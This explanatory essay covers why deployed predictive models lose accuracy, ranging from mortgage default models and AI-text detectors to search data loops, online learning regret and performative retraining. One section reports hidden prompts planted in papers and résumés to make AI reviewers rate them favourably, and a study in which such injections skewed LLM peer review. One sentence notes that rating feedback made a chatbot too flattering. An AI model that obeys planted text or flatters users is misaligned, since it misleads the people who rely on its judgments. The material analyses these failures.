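*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) finds securitization an unsatisfying explanation for the failure of default models, because the models kept failing after securitization collapsed. About 42% of new first mortgages went into securities issued without government backing in 2006, compared with 2% in 2019. Kiefer and Mayock trained a separate model on each year of loans from 2004 to 2016, using loans from the whole mortgage market, and tested each model on every year.

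A model trained on home-purchase loans from 2006 underpredicted defaults among those from 2007 by 37%. Giving it the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment reduced the shortfall to 12%. But a model trained on 2009 loans, also given the actual later economic data, overpredicted defaults in 2015 by 42%. A random forest, which can fit more complicated relationships than a logistic regression, was usually even less accurate.

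Careless lending can't explain why a model would predict too many defaults, so something else must have changed the link between borrowers' characteristics and their defaults. For loans from 2007, borrowing nearly the full value of a home raised the risk of default by about 18 percentage points compared with borrowing less than 60% of it. For loans from 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. Kiefer and Mayock attribute such changes to the economy, because borrowers with the same characteristics at the time of the loan can face very different shocks later.

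Their results make it harder to blame securitization for all of the earlier errors, but don't show that it had no effect. Their data begin in 2004, when securitization was already common, so they can't make a comparison with an earlier period. Many lenders also continued to sell loans after the crisis, and government-backed programmes took 61% of new first mortgages in 2019. Kiefer and Mayock note that lenders now deal repeatedly with a few well-informed buyers, which should make careless lending less profitable than before 2007.

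### Was it gaming, and did it grow with use?

Most of the behavior that Rajan and colleagues describe isn't strictly gaming, because the lenders didn't have to change the model's inputs. They could leave a borrower's score as it was and stop checking for problems it didn't show. The result was much the same, since loans again looked safer than they were and someone profited from the difference.

Borrowers could also have inflated their credit scores, so Rajan and colleagues looked for scores that dropped soon after a loan, as a temporarily inflated score would. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores than among those with low scores, and equally common for loans with low and full documentation. Inflated scores therefore can't explain why the model did worst on borrowers with low scores and little documentation.

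Other entries on the forms were false, which is gaming in the strict sense. Kling's *The New Fraud Paper* quotes research by Piskorski, Seru and Witkin on loans with false information about whether the owner would live in the home or whether it carried a second mortgage. Lenders charged more for these loans than for similar ones without the hidden risk, which suggests that they partly knew about it.

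Securitization grew between 1997 and 2006, not the number of users of any one default model. The two are connected because rating agencies and investors relied on such models to value the securities. The case is therefore an example of growing dependence, with more decisions based on the same few reported variables. But Rajan and colleagues had only yearly securitization figures for the whole market, not for each lender. Many other things changed over those ten years, so the steady rise in both securitization and error is weaker evidence than a comparison between lenders would be.

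The people who relied on the models were slow to adjust. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, months after the prices of top-rated subprime securities had begun to fall. Rajan told the University of Michigan, in *Subprime mortgage crisis*, that the real challenge is to recognise such changes as they happen. More historical data doesn't necessarily help, because it can mix loans from before and after the change.

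### Detectors of AI-made text and media

People who pass off AI-written essays as their own have a reason to evade detectors of AI-made content from the start. But a detector can be inaccurate even if nobody tries to evade it. In January 2023, OpenAI released a text detector that caught 26% of AI-written passages in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. If one passage in ten were AI-written, about three-quarters of the passages it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

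Experiments show that gaming can work. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) used a second model to reword AI-written passages. This cut the share that the detector DetectGPT caught from 70.3% to 4.6%, with false alarms held at 1%. But in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested still made almost no errors on text from a tool sold for disguising AI writing. In both studies the researchers did the disguising, so neither shows how often real writers try it or how well they succeed.

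*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real conditions by testing detectors on images, audio and video that people had posted on social media or submitted to a detection service during 2024. The AUC of open-source detectors was 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks. A detector that was nearly perfect on those benchmarks would be close to guessing on this material. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

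That is a large loss, but gaming may have had little to do with it. The newer material came from newer generators and was in many languages, so much of it would have been unfamiliar to the older detectors even if nobody had tried to evade them. A single collection from one year also can't show whether accuracy falls as more platforms adopt a detector. Researchers would need to test the same frozen detector on fresh material several times as its use grew, and compare the results with those of a similar detector that few people used.

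### Papers and job applications

Some researchers and job applicants have begun hiding text in their papers and résumés to influence the language models that may judge them. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers, from 14 institutions, that contained hidden requests for AI reviewers to assess them favourably. One author said the text was meant to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI, while the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that about 1% of its résumés contained such a trick.

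These figures count attempts, so we can't tell from them how many decisions changed. Suppose 1% of applicants insert such text, all of them would otherwise have been correctly rejected, and the text gets half of them accepted. Accuracy then falls by half a percentage point, or by five points if 10% of applicants do it. The loss doubles when places are limited, because for each applicant wrongly accepted, a deserving one is rejected.

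*Are We There Yet?* (Ye and colleagues, 2024) found that inserting text into papers raised the ratings language models gave them and reduced the models' agreement with human reviewers. In a simulation, manipulating 5% of reviews caused 12% of the papers ranked in the top 30% to drop out of that group. This supports the claim that gaming would cause errors if a conference relied on such reviews. The study didn't measure a loss of accuracy at any real conference, where human reviewers and editors may overrule the model or never use one.

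Wider use plausibly encourages this kind of gaming, because text addressed to a model is useless if only people read the application. The earlier argument about ten lenders also applies if one résumé can influence many employers' models at once. But the 10% and 1% figures come from two companies with different applicants and probably different ways of counting, so the gap between them is not evidence of how popularity affects gaming.

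Unlike the investors who bought subprime loans, screeners can find the evidence of this kind of gaming in the document. They can check for text that a human reader wouldn't see and remove it before the model assesses the application. Applicants who write ordinary, visible sentences to get a higher rating from the model will be much harder to deal with, because those sentences may look just like an honest description of a good candidate.

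## How much does a model gain from its users' data?

Users of a popular model bring it unfamiliar and gamed cases, but they also produce data that its developers can learn from. This *usage data* consists of users' queries, clicks, corrections and outcomes. It supposedly drives a loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose data then improves the model.

The strength of this loop depends on how much each round adds to the next. Suppose a search engine gains 100 users, and the improvement from their data attracts another 100k users, where k is a fraction. Those users attract another 100k², and so on. The total is

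100 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 100 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the 100 new users eventually become 200, and if k is 0.01, they become 101. If k reaches 1, the sum has no limit and one firm would end up with the whole market. The value of k depends on how fast the returns to extra data diminish, whether people switch to a better product, and which cases improve. Improvements on rare queries matter a lot if those queries together make up most of the traffic.

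Some investors doubt that the loop helps much. In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, Casado and Lauten (2019) argued that each new piece of data tends to cost more and add less than the one before, and that old data go stale. They were writing mainly about start-ups that sell to businesses, and these start-ups may have to pay people to collect and label data. The point about cost applies much less to a search engine, which can record clicks almost for free, but the value of those extra clicks still has to be measured.

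### An experiment with a small search engine

Google differs from its rivals in both its algorithm and its data, so comparing their results can't show how much of the difference comes from data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* with the help of Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, days before it shut down, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of data the algorithm used.

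The data recorded which links people clicked after each query. Cliqz collected them through browser software that observed its users' searches on every search engine, including Google. The researchers ranked one week's queries by popularity, split them into five groups and drew 1,000 from each. For each of these 5,000 queries, Cliqz produced results using 12 amounts of the data, from 100% down to 0.1%. The researchers also collected results from Google and Bing. Assessors rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which search engine produced them.

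The table shows the ratings and the gains from more data, both taken from the online supplement, *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* The gains are in points on the seven-point scale and are adjusted for differences between assessors and between queries.

| Queries | Share of searches | Cliqz's gain from 10% to 50% of its data | Cliqz's gain from 50% to 100% | Cliqz, all data | Bing | Google |
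|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 11% | −0.05 | 0.00 | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 |
| Popular | 6% | 0.24 | 0.03 | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Less popular | 10% | 0.61 | 0.05 | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 |
| Rare | 18% | 0.60 | 0.13 | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 |
| Rarest | 56% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 |

The second half of Cliqz's data added almost nothing to the ratings for the three more popular groups of queries, but it added 0.31 points for the rarest queries, whose rating was still rising with all the data included. The two rarest groups made up 74% of searches. Google's average lead over Cliqz, weighted by each group's traffic, was about 0.75 points, and these two groups accounted for about 93% of it.

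Going from 10% to 100% of the data raised the rating for the rarest queries by 0.93 points. Another tenfold increase with the same effect would almost close the one-point gap with Google, but that is a guess beyond the range of the experiment. Klein and colleagues leave open whether more data would have let Cliqz match Google, which might also have had a better algorithm for rare queries or a larger index of web pages.

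The way Cliqz reduced its data may exaggerate the gain. It multiplied the number of clicks on each link by the chosen fraction and rounded down, so a link with a single click disappeared even when the fraction was 90%. In an example in the supplement, a cut to 50% leaves only 4 of 15 clicks. Rare queries have few clicks, so the step from "50%" to 100% probably more than doubled their data. But Klein and colleagues think their estimates are too low, partly because they didn't retrain the algorithm on the smaller datasets. Retraining would probably have made its results even worse.

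Much of the gain also came from finding any results at all. With half its data, Cliqz returned an empty page for 27 of the roughly 300 rare and rarest queries, up from 15 with all its data. The researchers rated every empty page 1. If the 12 extra queries would otherwise have scored about 5, the empty pages alone account for about 0.16 points of the average loss of 0.22.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

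Cliqz was tiny, so its results don't show whether more data would still help a large search engine. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues studied this with records from Microsoft's Bing in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). They sampled 43,991 queries that had not appeared in Bing's records for a year and followed them through the next year, for a total of about 12 million searches. They measured quality by the *click rate*, the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result.

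Comparing common queries with rare ones would exaggerate the value of data, because many common queries, such as "facebook.com", are easy to answer. The researchers therefore compared each query with itself as its searches accumulated. But the people who make a query can change over that time. The first people to search for a news event may want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date and never click a link. The click rate could then fall even as the results improve.

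To deal with this, the researchers estimated how often people clicked each link when it was at the top for a given query, adjusting for the number of earlier searches. They then measured whether Bing moved links with higher click rates to the top as it collected more data. The method is valid only if extra data affect clicks solely through which links Bing shows and in what order. It would fail if, for example, Bing also used the data to redesign the page for particular queries.

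They fitted the curve

r = α + β × (n^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where r is the click rate and n is the number of earlier searches for the query. If θ were exactly 1, the curve would be logarithmic, and every doubling of the data would add the same amount. Their estimate was 0.95, which is close. For Bing as a whole, the formula implies that doubling the data would add about 0.6 percentage points to the click rate.

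Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches in which users click the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They assumed that this would multiply Bing's data by 4.28, which may be too low because Google has about 90% of the global market. But the click rate rises nearly logarithmically with data, so the estimate is not very sensitive to this assumption. By the same formula, even 20 times Bing's current data would raise the click rate only to about 26.3%.

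The researchers call this analysis more speculative than the rest of their paper because it needs strong assumptions. They also fitted the curve only to new queries, none of which had more than about 3,000 searches, and extended it to queries with millions. When they dropped the simplification that Bing learns only from searches for the same query, and let it learn from related queries too, the predicted click rate rose only slightly, to 25.0%.

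### Why both results can be right

Cliqz had far less data than Bing. In Klein and colleagues' ratings, Cliqz was a point behind Google on the rarest queries, but Bing was only 0.24 points behind. Allcott and colleagues found that Google's data would help Bing only a little, which would make sense if Bing already had most of the benefit that data could provide.

"Rare" also means different things in the two studies. Queries in Cliqz's rarest group appeared about once a week among its users, but Google may have seen some of them thousands of times. In Bing's records, 38.7% of searches were for queries that appeared fewer than 100 times in a year. By Allcott and colleagues' formula, 1,000 extra searches would add about 3.3 percentage points to the click rate of a query with 10 earlier searches, and about 0.01 points to one with 100,000. Both studies suggest that the same amount of extra data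 helps a search engine most on queries for which it has little.

The two studies disagree about popular queries. If every query's data grew 4.28-fold, Allcott and colleagues' formula would add about 1.0 percentage point for a query with 10 earlier searches and 1.6 points for one with 100,000. In the Cliqz experiment, Klein and colleagues found no improvement from extra data for the most popular queries. They tested such queries directly, whereas the formula extrapolates, so 24.8% may be too high. But assessors using a seven-point scale could have missed an improvement of one or two clicks per hundred searches.

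### Do better results attract more users?

A large improvement in the model can't sustain the loop unless it attracts users. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users. They paid some Google users to use Bing for two weeks, and reversed the order of Bing's results for part of this group. Those who saw the reversed results rated Bing's quality lower. When they could choose freely again, Bing's share among them was 3.4 percentage points lower than among people who had seen its normal results. The difference was not statistically significant, although the data are also consistent with a loss of up to 9 points.

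When the researchers combined this weak response with the small gain from data, the loop increased the effect of other changes on market share by only about 1%, so k in the formula above is about 0.01. Giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's simulated share at 88.9%. One reason is that people who never use Bing don't notice when it improves. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to try Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it afterwards, which suggests that Google keeps its share more because people are unfamiliar with Bing than because Google has more data.

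Klein and colleagues nevertheless favour making large search engines share their data. They think sharing is necessary for competition but probably not sufficient. This is compatible with the simulation, because better results for rare queries can help a small search engine's existing users even if nobody switches to it. The loop might also be stronger for a very small company, since data improved Cliqz's results much more than it would improve Bing's.

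### Longer histories and older data

A company can accumulate data by staying in business, even if it gains no users. Bajari and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of more time from the effect of more products in a study of Amazon's demand forecasts. Klein and colleagues report that the forecasts became more accurate as the data covered more time, but with diminishing returns. Adding more products helped much less.

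Both findings make sense statistically. If a product's weekly sales vary at random around a steady average, the error in estimating that average falls with the square root of the number of weeks. Going from 4 weeks to 16 halves the error, and halving it again takes 64 weeks. Sales of garden hoses, however, may be of little use in forecasting demand for a particular novel, so a shop that expands its range has more data in total but not necessarily more relevant data for each forecast.

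Data can also lose value as they age, some much faster than others. In Luu and colleagues' tests of ageing models, accuracy fell far faster at guessing politicians' parties than at predicting restaurant ratings. This suggests that ten-year-old reviews could still be useful for predicting ratings, while tweets of that age would be a poor guide to a politician's party.

Ageing limits the advantage of having started early. Suppose a company collects F units of data a year, and data lose half their value every h years. Its stock of useful data then approaches

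F × h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × F × h

If h is two years, the company can never have more than the equivalent of about 2.9 years of fresh data. A new rival with the same number of users would have half as much useful data as the company after two years and three-quarters as much after four. But a company with ten times as many users would have ten times as much in the long run, because F is ten times as large. Casado and Lauten are right that staleness weakens a head start, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having more users now.

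### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Some coding assistants now learn from their users within hours. The gains below are all self-reported by the companies that sell these products.

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs and penalises it for others. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

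0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Most of the benefit is thus fewer interruptions, which a model could achieve by withholding its weakest suggestions without writing better ones.

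In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company could release an updated version as often as every five hours. In a randomized comparison of versions, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These changes are much smaller than those Cursor reported for Tab, but harder to produce by simply withholding suggestions.

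Feedback of this kind goes out of date quickly even if programmers' habits stay the same, because the training method needs reactions to what the current model does, and every update makes earlier reactions less useful. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. The feedback is also noisy, so Jackson, Trapani and colleagues need large batches of it to make progress. Having many users is therefore an advantage. If Cursor can collect a batch in one hour, a rival with a hundredth of the traffic would need more than four days, and would have to keep the same model in use all that time.

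GitHub improved its own assistant in a different way. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the acceptance rate rose by 12% and that users accepted and kept 20% more characters. The company describes training on code from nearly 10 million repositories, followed by synthetic examples and reinforcement learning that rewarded suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. It used acceptance rates to test the model on real users, but doesn't describe training directly on their decisions. For a related model that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub designed an automatic grader to judge suggestions on unlabelled code. A company can therefore make similar kinds of improvement without training on every user's reaction. The percentages aren't comparable, though, because the products and their starting points differ.

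Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. GitHub found that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour short, simple suggestions, and a programmer may accept code that later turns out to contain a bug. Users' approval can be misleading in other products too. Ratings, for example, helped to make one chatbot too flattering.

None of these companies reported how its gains depended on the number of users. Cursor handles more than 400 million Tab requests a day, and a tenth of that might have been enough for the same improvement. Cursor could test this by repeating the Cliqz experiment with its own users' feedback. It would train copies of one model on feedback from 1%, 10% and 100% of its users and compare them on both common and unusual programming tasks.

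## Can online learning and retraining keep up with change?

To help a deployed model keep up with change, developers can update it after every case (online learning) or refit it at intervals (retraining). Both methods have mathematical guarantees, but these hold only under conditions that real products often fail to meet.

The guarantee for online learning assumes nothing about where the cases come from. They can drift, jump or come from somebody who is trying to cause errors. No method can promise a low error rate under those conditions, since nobody can predict a run of fair coin flips. The guarantee instead limits the learner's *regret*:

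regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight

Suppose a spam filter chooses among several rules and makes 600 errors on 10,000 messages. If the best single one of those rules would have made 500 errors on the same messages, the filter's regret is 100 errors, or 1% of the messages.

### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge is the best-known method for keeping regret low. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) describes it as a generalisation of the older weighted-majority algorithm.

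1. Give each of the K rules a weight of 1.
2. When a case arrives, pick a rule at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and use its prediction.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply the weight of every rule by e^(−η × loss). The loss is 1 for a rule that was wrong and 0 for one that was right, and η is a learning rate that the developer chooses.
4. Repeat for the next case.

With 100 rules and 10,000 cases, the learning rate with the best guarantee is about 0.061, so each error cuts a rule's weight by about 6%. A rule that has made 100 more errors than another has about 1/430 of the other's weight, so Hedge hardly ever uses it.

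To see why this works, consider the total weight of all the rules. Whenever Hedge has a high chance of making an error, rules with much of the weight must be wrong, so the total shrinks. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best rule, which shrinks only when that rule makes an error. Hedge therefore can't make many more errors than the best rule does. Over T cases, this argument gives

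expected regret ≤ (ln K) / η + ηT / 8

Raising the learning rate η reduces the first term, which accounts for starting without knowing which rule is best, but increases the second, which accounts for overreacting to single errors. The best η makes the two terms equal. With 100 rules and 10,000 cases, each is then about 76, so Hedge's expected error rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above that of the best fixed rule.

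*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives this bound in the form √((T/2) ln K). The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler proof, but its bound is twice as large, or 3.0 points in this example. Using 10,000 rules instead of 100 raises the tighter bound only from 1.5 to 2.1 points.

The bound holds even if an opponent knows the algorithm and all its past choices, provided that the opponent fixes each case before Hedge draws its rule. The random draw matters because an opponent can predict a filter that always uses whichever of two rules has made fewer errors so far. If the opponent keeps sending messages that this rule gets wrong and the other gets right, the filter is wrong every time, although each rule is wrong only about half the time. On the same messages, Hedge keeps the two weights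 nearly equal and is also wrong about half the time.

According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm can improve on Hedge's rate in the worst case. But the worst case is often too pessimistic. In easier conditions, following the best rule so far can keep total regret constant however many cases arrive.

### What low regret leaves out

An online learner can have low regret and still be very inaccurate. If the best of the 100 rules is wrong 40% of the time, Hedge can be wrong 41.5% of the time and remain within its regret guarantee.

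Hedge, which weights rules by their past errors, can have low regret and still lose much of its accuracy when the world changes. Suppose rule A is right 95% of the time for the first 5,000 cases and 55% for the next 5,000, while rule B does the reverse. Each is right 75% of the time overall. By the midpoint, rule A has made about 2,000 fewer errors, so Hedge gives it almost all the weight. Rule B needs nearly all of the second half to catch up, and Hedge ends up with about 75% accuracy. Its regret is close to zero because neither rule alone does better, but a learner that switched rules at the midpoint would have been right 95% of the time. A developer can reduce this problem by giving less weight to old errors, but the algorithm will then react more to chance.

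Hedge also needs the outcome of every case to determine which rules were wrong. A spam filter can get these outcomes from users who correct its decisions. A lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, so it can't score the rules that would have accepted her.

Even when every outcome is observed, regret compares the learner with other rules only on the cases that arrived. Under another rule, people might have behaved differently, which would have changed the cases.

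### Regret when people respond to the rule

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, used a different benchmark for classifiers that people try to game. As before, x stands for a person's original features, and Δ(x, f) is what that person presents under rule f. If the institution uses rule fₜ on the t-th person, both kinds of regret start from its actual total loss, Σ loss(fₜ, Δ(xₜ, fₜ)). They differ in what they subtract:

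- Ordinary regret, also called external regret, subtracts the lowest total that any fixed rule f would have had on the features people actually presented: min Σ loss(f, Δ(xₜ, fₜ)).
- *Stackelberg regret* subtracts the lowest total that any fixed rule f would have had if people had responded to f itself: min Σ loss(f, Δ(xₜ, f)).

The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied games in which one side moves first.

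The gap between ordinary regret and Stackelberg regret can be large. In the earlier example, ten lenders have applicants who can each fake up to 20 points. If the lenders set the bar at 60, everyone with a true score between 40 and 60 shows exactly 60, and the lenders wrongly approve the 10% of applicants whose true scores are between 40 and 50. On these reported scores, no other bar would have done better. A bar just above 60 would keep out everyone who faked, but half of them are qualified, so the error would still be 10%. Ordinary regret is therefore zero. But if the lenders had published a bar of 70, they would have made no errors, so their Stackelberg regret is 1,000 errors per 10,000 applicants.

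Ordinary regret can also grow while Stackelberg regret stays at zero. Suppose a lender ignores a feature that is easy to fake, and its rule is wrong for 10% of applicants. Because nobody bothers to fake the feature, a rule that used it would have been wrong for only 5% of the same applicants. Ordinary regret grows by 5 errors per 100 applicants, which suggests that the lender should switch. But if it switched, people would start faking the feature and the error rate might rise to 30%. Stackelberg regret takes this response into account, and it is zero because the lender already has the better rule.

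Chen and colleagues proved that this conflict can be unavoidable. In the worst cases, any sequence of rules that makes average ordinary regret vanish leaves a constant amount of Stackelberg regret per person, and vice versa. They also designed an algorithm for Stackelberg regret and proved that its guarantee is close to the best possible. A company that publishes its rule therefore can't assume that running Hedge will help it learn to deal with gaming. Even Hedge's guarantee for ordinary regret may fail, because people see which rule the company has drawn before they respond.

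### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Retraining has a similar problem, because each new model can change the data used to train the next. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

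They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using that model. Each round of retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of the average loss of θ on D(θₜ)

A *stable point* is a model that this step leaves unchanged because it is already the best model for the data that results from deploying it.

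Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance is the least average amount by which cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model.
- *Smoothness*, β, is a maximum for how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.

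The theorem holds that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining makes a smaller change than the one before.

The simplest example is a model that predicts a single number. Suppose the average outcome is 1 + s × the last prediction, where s is the strength of the feedback. Predicting the average outcome minimizes squared error, so retraining sets each new prediction to 1 + s × the last one. The strong convexity and smoothness constants are equal for this loss, so the theorem requires s to be between −1 and 1.

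| Feedback, s | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | Approach 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, … | Approach 0.67, alternating above and below it |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, … | Grow without limit |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, … | Swing ever more widely |

When s is 0.5, the gap between each prediction and the average outcome it leads to halves each round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. When s is 1.2, the gap grows by 20% each round. A stable point still exists at −5, but retraining moves the prediction away from it.

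Retraining converges very slowly when s is close to 1. Getting from 0 to within 1% of the stable point takes 7 rounds when s is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.9, and 459 when it is 0.99. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the same ratio of sensitivity to curvature also determines whether a model at the stable point can give valid uncertainty ranges for its predictions.

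s measures how much outcomes depend on the model, so it may increase if more decisions rely on the model's predictions. Monthly retraining that worked well when few people used the model could then become too slow, or make each version worse than the last.

### How much the theorem covers

Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any of the theorem's conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise. This could describe a road that jams whenever an app predicts light traffic and stays clear whenever it predicts a jam. With retraining, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and each has a squared error of 1, the maximum possible. Retraining never settles on a constant prediction of a half, which would have a squared error of 0.25.

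The conditions aren't always necessary, though. The researchers simulated a bank that repeatedly retrained a credit model on data from 18,357 real borrowers, who could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. A more gradual method, which adjusts the model slightly after each deployment, also settled when responses were weak, although none of the simulations met the conditions the researchers had proved sufficient for it. A formula generated the borrowers' responses, so the simulation doesn't show how strongly real applicants react.

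The theorem also assumes that people respond fully and immediately to each new model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, studied populations that also depend on their own past. In their simplest example, the new outcome is

1 + ε × the previous outcome + ε × the prediction

Retraining now converges only if ε is below 0.5, instead of below 1. When ε is 0.6, each change in the prediction is 1.2 times the last, as in the diverging case above.

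This happens because the response builds up over time. If the bank kept its model unchanged, raising the prediction by 1 would raise the outcome by 0.6 at first but eventually by 0.6 / (1 − 0.6), or 1.5. A company that measured only the first response would wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

Brown and colleagues found that ordinary retraining still converges when the feedback is weak enough. A company can also wait until people have adjusted to a model before retraining it. When several groups adjust at different speeds, waiting takes about as many rounds of deployment as retraining every round, but fewer rounds of retraining, which helps if training is expensive.

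### A stable model need not be the most accurate

At a stable point, the latest data give no sign that another model would do better. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares this to an echo chamber. Another model might still have a lower loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model's predicted chance of heads is ½ + θX. The actual chance is

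½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the effect of the prediction. The stable model has θ = μ / (1 − ε), but the model with the lowest squared error has θ = μ / (1 − 2ε).

For example, let μ and ε both be 0.2, and take the cases where X is 1.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
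| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's probabilities are exactly right. The optimal model's are exaggerated, but this makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. The optimal model has a lower error only because it changes the data. On the stable model's data, its error would be 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

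Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable point is close to every optimal one if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data. But *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) showed that the gap between them can be large when a model affects the spread of outcomes as well as their average.

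Suppose again that the average outcome is 1 + 0.5 × the prediction, but that the standard deviation is now 0.5 + 0.5 × the prediction. Retraining still arrives at a prediction of 2, which equals the average outcome, but the standard deviation is then 1.5 and the average squared error is 2.25. A prediction of 0.5 would miss the average by 0.75 but reduce the standard deviation to 0.75. Its average squared error would be 1.125, half as much. If the prediction affected only the average, retraining would have led to the best prediction.

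Kabra and Patel also found that retraining never fully settles if the developer collects the same number of cases each round, because each sample contains random error that feeds into the next model. The resulting error can still be small. With 100 cases per round and outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 0.10 without feedback, 0.12 when s is 0.5 and 0.23 when s is 0.9. Retraining does settle if the developer collects more cases in each successive round, or penalizes changes from the previous model more heavily each time. But the penalty also makes the model slower to respond when the world changes for other reasons.

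A suitable penalty on large parameters can correct the gap between the stable and optimal models. Setting the penalty exactly requires knowing how the data respond to the model, which is usually the hard part. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check that a model is stable by retraining once on the data collected after its deployment, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every alternative model.

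### When feedback is too strong for ordinary retraining

When retraining diverges, a company can sometimes find the stable point another way. For the single number with s = 1.2, it only has to solve x = 1 + 1.2x. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that, in general, finding a stable point is PPAD-complete just past the threshold where retraining stops being reliable. This means that it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

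This is true even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly, as long as the model has many parameters that must stay within limits. Without those limits, the developer could solve a set of linear equations. Like other results of this kind, this result concerns the worst case, so many real problems could be easier.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that every outcome contains a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and that the model adds to it:

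average outcome = stable part + β × prediction

Here β is the strength of the feedback, not the smoothness in the earlier theorem. If the developer adds a penalty of δ × the squared prediction to the loss, retraining gives

new prediction = (stable part + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control feedback of any strength. If β is 1.2, the predictions would diverge without a penalty. With δ at 1, the predictions for a video with a stable part of 1 minute are 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.98, ..., approaching 1.25.

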